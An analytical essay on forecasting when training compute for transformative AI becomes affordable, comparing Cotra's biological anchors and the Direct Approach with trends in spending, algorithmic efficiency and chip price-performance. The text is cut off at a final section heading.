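# Will the computing power for transformative AI be affordable when chips stop improving?

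## The question and the quantities in it

Some forecasts of AI's future depend on comparing how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the world economy with how much computation the richest buyer could ever pay for. For decades computation has become cheaper, and AI developers have spent more and more on their largest models. Both trends must end, because new chips will at some point stop making computation materially cheaper, and no company or government can put more than some share of an economy into one project. If training such a system takes less computation than these two limits allow, somebody will eventually be able to pay for it. Otherwise, cheaper chips and bigger budgets will not be enough on their own.

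The best-known forecast built on this comparison is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated the computing power required largely by analogy with the human brain, then projected when a buyer could afford it. She released the report as a work in progress and asked readers not to share its charts widely, but it became influential. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing and AI, wrote in 2022 that people working on AI governance were already using the results, though its evidence was anecdotal. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative, though he helped run the organisation that employed Cotra. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports later estimates of several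 of her inputs by participants in a forecasting tournament.

Before Cotra used this approach, Ray Kurzweil and others had asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra says they mistakenly left out the cost of finding the program that such a computer should run. In machine learning, training is the search for that program, and it takes far more computation than running the finished model for a moment. The quantity to estimate is therefore the cost of training.

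### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) comes from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which an AI technology could pass in any of several ways. It could do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or work that accounts for more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or it could drive the transition directly, for instance as a means of surveillance or as a weapon. The definition does not depend on whether the system has feelings or can do everything a human can.

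Forecasters need something easier to measure, and they have mostly chosen economic growth. Cotra told Filan that she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* dates transformative AI to the first year in which gross world product exceeds its previous peak by 30%. A 30% jump in energy consumption or a fall in the human population below one billion would also count.

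Cotra and Epoch AI use similar growth thresholds but apply them to different events. Cotra's is met once a model exists that would raise growth that much if people used copies of it everywhere, while Epoch AI's is met only once the growth appears in the statistics. The same technology would therefore meet Epoch AI's threshold later, because adoption takes time, and Epoch AI expects that lag to exceed a year.

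### Counting computation

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, is the number of these operations performed per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train, according to outside estimates; OpenAI has not published a figure. Google's PaLM, from the year before, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth as much, according to Epoch AI. One chip sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 630 years to do GPT-4's training, and ten thousand such chips would need 23 days. Both would perform the same number of FLOP, so the training would cost the same at a fixed price per FLOP.

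Numbers this large are easier to compare in factors of ten, called orders of magnitude. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP uses 500 times as much computation as GPT-4's, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more.

Models need data and good algorithms as well as compute. One practical reason to base a forecast on compute is that it has a unit of measurement, which algorithms lack. Epoch AI argues that data is a looser constraint than compute. Training compute is proportional to the size of the model times the amount of training data, and it is efficient to increase both at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires only about ten times as much data.

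The case against algorithms as the main driver is weaker. Epoch AI contrasted a ten-billion-fold growth in compute since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. But the 44-fold figure comes from image recognition alone, and Epoch AI's later essay cited research finding that better algorithms had contributed about as much as better hardware to chess engines and to several kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. Any serious comparison therefore has to include algorithms too.

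### The comparison

Let S be the dollars that a buyer spends on one training run, and P the price-performance, the FLOP that one dollar buys. Affordable compute, A, is their product:

A = S × P

Let R be the compute requirement, the training compute that would suffice for TAI with the algorithms of a stated year. The buyer can afford the training run when R ≤ A, that is, when R ≤ S × P.

Both S and P depend on conventions. In Cotra's framework, S covers only the final training run, not the experiments leading up to it or the researchers' salaries. P should count the operations a dollar actually buys in that run, and chips in real training runs work well below their advertised peak. Cotra assumed about a third of peak, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the hardware side of such forecasts. At that rate, taking P from the specification sheet would overstate it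 about threefold. Dollar figures should also be adjusted to a single year's prices so that inflation isn't counted as growth in spending.

R is stated for a particular date because better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, R falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate this for a buyer who can at first afford only a tenth of R.

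| Case | Spending S | FLOP per dollar P | Affordable compute A | Requirement R | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | No |
| Ten times the spending | $10 billion | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | Yes |
| Ten times the price-performance | $1 billion | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | Yes |
| Ten times better algorithms | $1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | Yes |

A tenfold gain in spending, price-performance or algorithms would close the gap alone. Smaller gains in all three can also close it, because they multiply. Twice the spending, twice the price-performance and algorithms two and a half times better also make a factor of ten, which is why slow trends matter so much here.

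Some forecasters calculate R using the algorithms of a base year and count later algorithmic improvements as an increase in the buyer's compute. If G is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since that year, the condition becomes R ≤ S × P × G, and the right-hand side is the buyer's effective compute. The result is the same as long as each improvement is counted only once, either by lowering R or by raising G. G is the hardest of the three gains to measure. Researchers often measure it on one task, and Epoch AI warns that tricks that help only with that task will make general progress look faster than it is.

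Nobody knows R, so forecasters give it as a probability distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. The probability that the buyer can afford R is then the probability that R is no larger than A. Cotra treated R as uncertain in this way but used a single projected value of A for each year.

### Affordable by a date, ever affordable, arrived

People often conflate three questions: whether R is affordable by some year Y, whether it is ever affordable once S and P have stopped growing, and when TAI would arrive.

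Suppose that affordable compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP in 2040, goes on growing, and stops at 10³¹ in 2070, when chips no longer improve and spending has hit its ceiling. Suppose too that a forecaster, working with the algorithms of 2070, gives a 60% chance that R is at most 10³¹. That 60% is the feasibility probability. The chance that R is affordable by 2040 has to be lower, say 25%, because less compute is on offer and the algorithms are older. The remaining 40% covers cases in which R is beyond reach at the limits, and waiting a few more decades does little for them. (If the feasibility probability in this example were 45%, there would be no year by 2070 in which the chance of affordability passed one half.)

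The word "ever" needs two qualifications. First, algorithms may keep improving after chips stop, which would lower R and make more cases affordable, so a feasibility probability means little unless we know which year's algorithms it assumes. Second, if the spending ceiling is a share of the economy, it rises as the economy grows. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that in Cotra's projection, economic growth is the only thing that still adds compute once prices and algorithms reach their assumed limits. An economy growing at 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold, so the probability of affordability nearly levels off. This plateau follows from the limits the forecaster chose, so it is only as reliable as those limits.

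Cotra estimated when a buyer could afford to train a single model whose copies, used everywhere, would transform the economy, and she used that date as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She told Filan that it could arrive earlier, because a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some conventional programming, might transform the economy before anyone could afford the single large one. It could also arrive later if the training data, or the simulated environments in which a model practises, were still missing when the money was available.

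S × P ignores how long the training run takes. Filan gave Cotra the example of a 10³⁰ FLOP run on a computer that does 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which would take about 10⁵ days, or roughly three centuries. More machines shorten the run only if they can work at the same time. Cotra answered that they mostly can, because a training run with 100 million examples can often process 100,000 at once and finish in 1,000 successive steps. She thought this would probably hold for low and middling values of R but was unsure about the highest.

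Overall, she expected her model to put too much probability on early dates, because of obstacles such as regulation, and too little on late ones, because researchers with decades to work will probably find approaches other than scaling up the methods of 2020. Epoch AI, which reports this view, also suggests treating the date when the single large model becomes affordable as a soft upper bound on the date of TAI. That seems right only if money is the main obstacle, since a shortage of data or a legal ban could delay TAI beyond that date.

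### Why growth in spending may end first

S and P both multiply affordable compute, but they have different kinds of limits. Spending on a training run can grow much faster than the economy only while it is a small share of the economy, and exponential growth soon makes that share large.

Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion in an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the United States', that grows at 3% a year. If spending on the largest run doubles every year, it reaches 1% of the economy, the ceiling that Cotra assumed, in less than nine years. If it doubles every two years, it takes 18 years. Even if the ceiling were the entire economy, spending that doubled every year would reach it only about seven years after passing 1%. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy.

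Price-performance (P), the FLOP that a dollar buys, is limited by physics and the economics of making chips, not by the size of the economy. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, it rose by about twelve orders of magnitude between the 1960s and the 2020s. If spending rose that much from $1 billion, it would reach some thirty million times the output of the American economy. The limits on P may be far off or near. If chips stopped improving within ten years while spending doubled only every two years, price-performance would stall before spending did.

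The spending limit could rise if AI that falls short of transformative still does enough of the economy's work to speed up growth, because a fixed share of output would then buy more computing power. Epoch AI considers its own projections conservative partly because they assume past growth rates will continue. Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy extends Cotra's framework to include this feedback from partial automation.

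## How much compute transformative AI would require

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so forecasters have to estimate R indirectly. They usually pick several quantities that R might resemble, turn each into a probability distribution, and average the distributions with weights that reflect how plausible each comparison seems. If comparison i has weight wᵢ, the overall probability that x FLOP would be enough is

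Pr(R ≤ x) = w₁ × Pr₁(R ≤ x) + w₂ × Pr₂(R ≤ x) + …

Cotra used six comparisons, which she called biological anchors. Three involve training a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and they differ only in their horizon, which is how long the model must act before anyone can judge how well it did. The medians in the table are hers, and the final column allows for better algorithms.

| Anchor | What R should resemble | Median R with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Median R by 2100 |
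|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | Training a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 × 10³¹ |
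| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10³⁶ |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% | not estimated |

With 2020 algorithms, there is at least a 12.5% chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough for transformative AI. This counts half of the short-horizon anchor's 20% weight and at least half of the lifetime anchor's 5%, but not whatever the lower tails of the other anchors add. At 10⁴¹ FLOP, the chance is about 85%.

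The weights are Cotra's judgements. She put 80% on the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute, and said she could see someone going as low as one third, but not much lower. She also thought 25% would be defensible for the "none of these" row.

### The anchors at the extremes

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or 32 years. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, largely because machine-learning systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. She then discounted amounts of compute that developers had already tried or could easily have bought, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. She still gave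 this anchor a weight of only 5%, because if transformative AI were that cheap, a rich company would probably have built it already, or at least built something very profitable along the way.

For the evolution anchor, she multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, about what a nematode worm's nervous system performs. On her figures, evolution used as much compute in about a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's whole training run (10²³ FLOP). She suspected that engineers could use less compute than evolution did, for example because natural populations are larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy test of intelligence.

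Others think 10⁴¹ is too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their criticisms and estimates of how much compute each would add. The most common criticism is that Cotra counted the animals' brains but not the environment in which they evolved. Estimates of the compute needed for the environment run from about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹, to 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Another criticism is that evolution may have been lucky to produce intelligence on Earth, since we could not have existed to observe a failure. Allowing for that could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

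Ahuja and Schmidt start with the solar energy that reached the Earth and convert it into computation at the efficiency of a human body. This gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰, close to Cotra's figure. But they distinguish the computation that evolution used from the computation that engineers would need to repeat the result, and only the second is R. I therefore think the agreement supports her arithmetic more than the anchor.

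The genome anchor assumes a model as computationally powerful as the brain but with only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, since it would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so she also applied the anchor to a much smaller system that learns new video games as quickly as a person. The anchor implied that this system would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but nobody had built one.

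### The long-horizon anchor, step by step

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and Cotra used one formula for all of them:

R = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds, and N is the number of training samples, each one horizon long. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second, however fast the computer runs.

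1. **The brain's speed.** Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy drew on more than 30 experts and four methods of estimating the FLOP/s that would match the brain. One ingredient is that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Cotra's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. **The model's speed.** She assumed that artificial designs are ten times less efficient than the brain, so F = 10¹⁶.
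3. **Parameters.** A network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and at human speed it would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second. The product lies between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. Cotra took about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
4. **Training samples.** Larger models need more data. In a smaller worked example she set N at 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. Here that comes to 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, roughly two per parameter.
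5. **Horizon.** The median for this anchor is one subjective year, so H = 3.2 × 10⁷.

Multiplying the central values gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, about twice her stated median of 10³⁸. The same calculation gives about 7 times her median for the medium horizon and 20 times her median for the short horizon. These products need not match her medians because she combined whole distributions.

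R is proportional to the horizon length, H, which could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of data, learns very inefficiently. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and still could not do most language-based jobs. So training may have to select for the ability to learn, as evolution did, and evolution took a generation of months or years to test whether a change helped.

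She has several reasons for expecting a shorter horizon. People can reward steps they expect to help later, so the model can learn without waiting for the outcome. Long decisions can often be broken into short pieces of reasoning. Some skills learned on short problems also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes and still won games that last twenty minutes.

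A real training run would mix horizons, and R depends heavily on the mixture. In one model Cotra tried, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of a billion seconds. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies R by about 150,000.

### Yudkowsky's objection

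Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks numbers of this kind are almost useless for estimating R. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He expects researchers to build transformative AI using a method nobody has found yet, not by running the methods of 2020 on vastly larger computers.

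Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky reluctantly places his anchor somewhere between evolution, which finds solutions blindly, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from its experience. He expects new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. Cotra's unadjusted figures are 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution and 10²⁴ FLOP for childhood, so his range is about as wide as hers.

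One reply is that a better method just does something already possible more efficiently, which Cotra's framework counts as algorithmic progress. This seems to me only a partial answer. She modelled algorithmic progress as a steady decline in the compute required, down to a floor, and a new method could suddenly reduce the requirement below that floor.

Holden Karnofsky concedes more in his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. That defence works better for affordability than for dates. If Yudkowsky is right that new methods will mostly make AI cheaper to train, the true R lies below the anchors, and the chance that someone can eventually pay for it is higher than Cotra's distribution implies. People who expect R to lie above the evolution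 anchor should put that chance lower.

### The Direct Approach

R can also be estimated without using the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) criticizes the biological anchors for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude and making no predictions that anyone could check before human-level AI arrives. Instead, it proposes the Direct Approach, which extrapolates from measurements of language models.

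It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's size and training data to its loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The law they use comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla research and has the form

loss = floor + a / (parameters)^0.34 + b / (tokens)^0.28

The floor reflects the unpredictability of human writing, and no amount of compute can reduce the loss below it. The method works because the excess loss, the part above the floor, also measures how much evidence a perfect judge would get per token, on average, that a model rather than a person wrote the text.

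Suppose a judge starts with even odds and stops when 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. If the excess loss is 0.02 per token, a perfect judge needs about 110 tokens. Human experts notice less, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a "slowdown factor". Epoch AI polled its staff on this factor and used a median of 53, with most of the probability between 10 and 290. A human expert would then need about 5,800 tokens, slightly more than the 5,600 in a typical scientific paper.

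Reducing the excess loss to 0.02 takes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law. The argument is that if experts cannot tell the model's papers from those of human scientists, the model can do science, and cheap automated science would probably be transformative.

The compute required depends heavily on how long the text has to be. Liu notes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the excess loss doubles the time a judge needs to tell the model's text from a human's. With the exponents above, halving the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI's staff put the required length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. At the median length, the requirement is about 10³⁴ FLOP, several thousand times the figure for a single paper.

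The method gives an upper bound because a model can be good at a task without being mistaken for a person. For example, a Go program can win while playing in a style no human would. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) describes the output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on the scaling law continuing to hold. Epoch AI turned the bound into an estimate by multiplying its distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale by five sevenths, so a bound of 10³² FLOP becomes an estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP. It gave no derivation for the five sevenths.

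Two of the assumptions look especially fragile. The scaling law has to hold over many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested, and researchers fitted it to internet text rather than to science. The slowdown factor came from a poll, though Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that would measure it. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who or what wrote it, and the experimenters would compare their speed with that of a perfect judge. This experiment could narrow the range considerably, which is an advantage over the biological anchors.

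*A proposed method for forecasting AI*, a post about the same approach, gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. Cotra's short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon medians all fall in that range. The methods share few inputs, so the overlap is some evidence for the estimates, but ranges this wide could easily overlap even if the estimates were wrong.

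### How better algorithms lower the requirement

Estimates of how fast better algorithms lower R vary widely, and small differences compound. Cotra assumed that R halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence, the 44-fold gain in image recognition, implies a faster rate of one halving every 16 months. Epoch AI later used an estimate for computer vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775). Alexander's later review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, puts actual progress at 200% a year, a tripling, where Cotra had forecast about 30%.

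| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall in R over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 7 to 32 times |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 180 times |
| Epoch AI, computer vision, central estimate | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| Epoch AI, computer vision, 80% interval | 1.8 to 6 times | 280 times to 56 million times |
| Astral Codex Ten, recent progress | 3 times | 59,000 times |

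None of these rates can continue indefinitely. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2100, the long-horizon requirement would fall from 10³⁸ FLOP to less than a single operation. Forecasters therefore limit how far the requirement can fall. Cotra allowed more improvement for the anchors that require more compute, reasoning that less efficient methods have more room to improve. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors can fall by about two orders of magnitude, the genome and medium-horizon anchors by three, the long-horizon anchor by four and the evolution anchor by five. The evolution anchor's median thus falls from 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2020 to 10³⁶ by 2100.

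Epoch AI treated the limit as uncertain too. Its median estimate is about five orders of magnitude beyond the algorithms of 2023, with an 80% interval from roughly two to twelve. This estimate also came from a staff poll, and I know of no good way to measure the limit.

A faster rate of algorithmic progress brings forward the date at which a given R becomes affordable. But if chips go on improving for decades, algorithms may well have reached their floor by the time computation stops getting cheaper, and the feasibility probability would then depend on the floor and hardly at all on the rate. At Cotra's rates, R would reach its floor between about 2040 and 2055 if it fell at full speed until then. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, it would take four to ten years from 2020, so either progress is about to slow sharply or her floors are too high. Lower floors would raise the feasibility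 probability.

### What the models trained so far rule out

The largest published estimate for a training run appears to be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, and the world economy is growing at nowhere near 30% a year. This is evidence against low values of R. The simplest way to account for it is to remove the part of the distribution below the largest run and rescale the rest to sum to one.

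Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that R, the compute transformative AI requires, will eventually be affordable, and 10 of those 60 percentage points are for values of R below the largest run so far. Since that run didn't produce transformative AI, those 10 points are ruled out, which leaves 50 out of 90, or 56%. Other things being equal, each larger run that fails to produce transformative AI therefore makes it slightly less likely that it will ever be affordable.

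A sharp cutoff in the probability distribution is unrealistic, because if 10²⁵ FLOP was clearly not enough, twice that probably isn't either. Cotra set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, AlphaStar's level, left it unchanged above 10²⁷, and reduced it on a sliding scale in between. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5% of each of the others. Barnett and Besiroglu instead treated the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. In their approach, a year without transformative AI at 10²⁵ FLOP also somewhat lowers the probability of requirements just above 10²⁵.

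Taken at face value, Grok 4's run adds little to Cotra's update, since 5 × 10²⁶ lies inside the range that she had already discounted. But her R assumes 2020 algorithms, and Grok 4 had the benefit of five more years of progress. At her own rates of improvement the run was worth 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. If efficiency tripled every year, it was worth about 10²⁹, which is above the lifetime anchor's median and within two orders of magnitude of the short-horizon anchor's. So fast algorithmic progress lowers R but also means that developers have already tried more of the cheap possibilities. (The cut should stay soft for another reason: a model that could transform the economy would take time to do so.)

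What AI can do in 2026 is evidence about the rest of the distribution. In 2020 Cotra wrote that GPT-3 had not performed tasks that would take a person several minutes of thought. She estimated that a model able to learn a new video game as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, roughly what GPT-4 used. The leading models of late 2026 can work out many unfamiliar games and finish software tasks that take skilled people hours. As far as outsiders can tell, their training did not include tasks anywhere near a subjective year long.

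This should probably move some, but not all, of the weight from the long-horizon and evolution anchors to the short- and medium-horizon ones. Some should stay because the case for long horizons was based on the skill of learning a job over several months, which is different from finishing a well-specified task in a day, and because people still set the goals and check much of the work.

### Running the model

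Transformative AI requires compute both to train a model and to run copies of it throughout the economy. Open Philanthropy notes that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it. Cotra's framework links the two through F, the FLOP per subjective second.

The running requirement has two parts. The first is capacity. A training run of 10³¹ FLOP that lasts 10⁷ seconds, about four months, needs hardware that sustains 10²⁴ FLOP/s. If F is 10¹⁶, that hardware could afterwards run 10⁸ copies at human speed, somewhat fewer than the number of workers in the United States. The hardware for a 10³⁴ FLOP run of the same length could run a thousand times as many. If R is only 10²⁸, the number drops to 100,000, and the developer would need far more hardware to transform an economy than to train the model. Capacity is therefore a constraint mainly when R is low.

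An hour of work at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This costs $360 at the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra used for 2020, which she called optimistic. It costs $90 at the 4 × 10¹⁷ that Epoch AI used for 2023, and $36 at 10¹⁸. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires work at about the cost of employing people, so a model of this size would have been too expensive for most jobs in 2023. It would be cheap enough for many jobs in rich countries if price-performance improved a few-fold.

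A model that reasons at length or makes many attempts at each task would cost more to run. If it needed 100 times as much computation per hour of useful work, it would cost $3,600 an hour even at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. That figure would fall only with cheaper computation or more efficient models, not with a larger training budget.

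## How cheap computing can become before chips stop improving

### Today's price

A reasonable starting price is $55,000 for a chip with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases this on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which costs roughly $4 million. The price also covers servers, networking and other equipment. Nesov assumes that a training run uses 40% of the peak speed, or 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s.

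How much computing a dollar buys then depends on how long the buyer uses the chip. Over four years, the chip performs 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.3 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. If the buyer charges the whole purchase to a single training run of 3.5 months, a dollar buys 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a fourteenth as much, because the run is about a fourteenth as long.

Either way of counting can be right. An AI company that will reuse its chips for later models and for customers should charge each run only for the share of the chips' working life it uses. A government that builds a data centre for one project and has no other use for it should count the full cost. In either case, S and P must follow the same convention. A billion dollars buys 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it covers only one run's share of the cost, but only 1.7 × 10²⁶ if it covers the whole cluster, so multiplying a whole-cluster budget by the four-year price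 would overstate affordable compute more than tenfold.

Neither figure includes electricity, which is still cheap by comparison. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws 1,100 watts uses about $1,900 of electricity in four years, or 3.5% of its purchase price.

Epoch AI has a newer price estimate, but it covers only chips. It estimates that at the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, which is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision, twice the baseline's 4.5 × 10¹⁰. Most of the difference is probably due to costs other than chips, which Epoch's estimate excludes. Nvidia's older H100 chip, for example, sold for $26,000 to $30,000, while Nesov puts its all-in cost at $45,000 to $49,000. So $55,000 is still the better basis for a training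 budget.

### What Moore's law combines

Moore's law usually refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People now use the name for the falling price of computing in general, which combines several trends that move at different speeds and may stop at different times.

Growth in transistor density, the original trend, has slowed. Nvidia's largest data-centre chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and 80 billion in 2022 on about the same area of silicon, a gain of 30% a year. Its 2024 successor fits 104 billion on each piece of silicon, a gain of about 14% a year. Greater density makes transistors cheaper only if the cost of making a given area of silicon doesn't rise as fast. Nesov doubts that this cost will fall, because manufacturing keeps getting more complicated.

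Packaging makes up for some of this. The 2024 chip has 208 billion transistors because it joins two pieces of silicon. Nvidia has to make twice the silicon, but data centres save on surrounding equipment because they need fewer packages and cables for the same speed. However, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the silicon that does the arithmetic, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

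Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured several of the other trends in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by fitting exponential curves to the fastest Nvidia data-centre chips of each year from 2007 to 2025. The rates in the table are theirs, except for speed per dollar, which is calculated from their figures for speed and price.

| Trend in the fastest chips | Growth a year | Doubling time |
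|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | 1.6 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 37% | 2.2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| Launch price | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Power draw | 8.6% | 8.5 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 13 years |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers from its memory, has grown much more slowly than the speed at which chips calculate, so chips spend more time idle until data arrives. This affects training less, because each fetched number can be used many times. For work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows only about 6% a year. Better system design can offset some of this. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

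Epoch AI's data insight of August 2026 measures price-performance more directly. It covers 24 kinds of AI chip from several makers and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The interval is wide because three years cover only about two generations of chips. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which works out to the same annual rate over a longer period.

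The average also depends on who makes the chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as the average purchase, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit. An outside buyer would probably pay more than Google does for the TPU.

Removing the inflation adjustment from Epoch AI's estimate lowers it from 49% to 45%, closer to the 37% in the longer Nvidia series and the 42% from Nesov's comparison of H100 and Blackwell systems. Recent gains have therefore been roughly 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. Progress may have been slowing over a longer period, though. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) extrapolates a century-long trend to a roughly thousandfold gain by 2030, but a former chip designer replied in the comments that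 successive hundredfold gains had taken six years, then nine, then eleven.

### Gains that can happen only once

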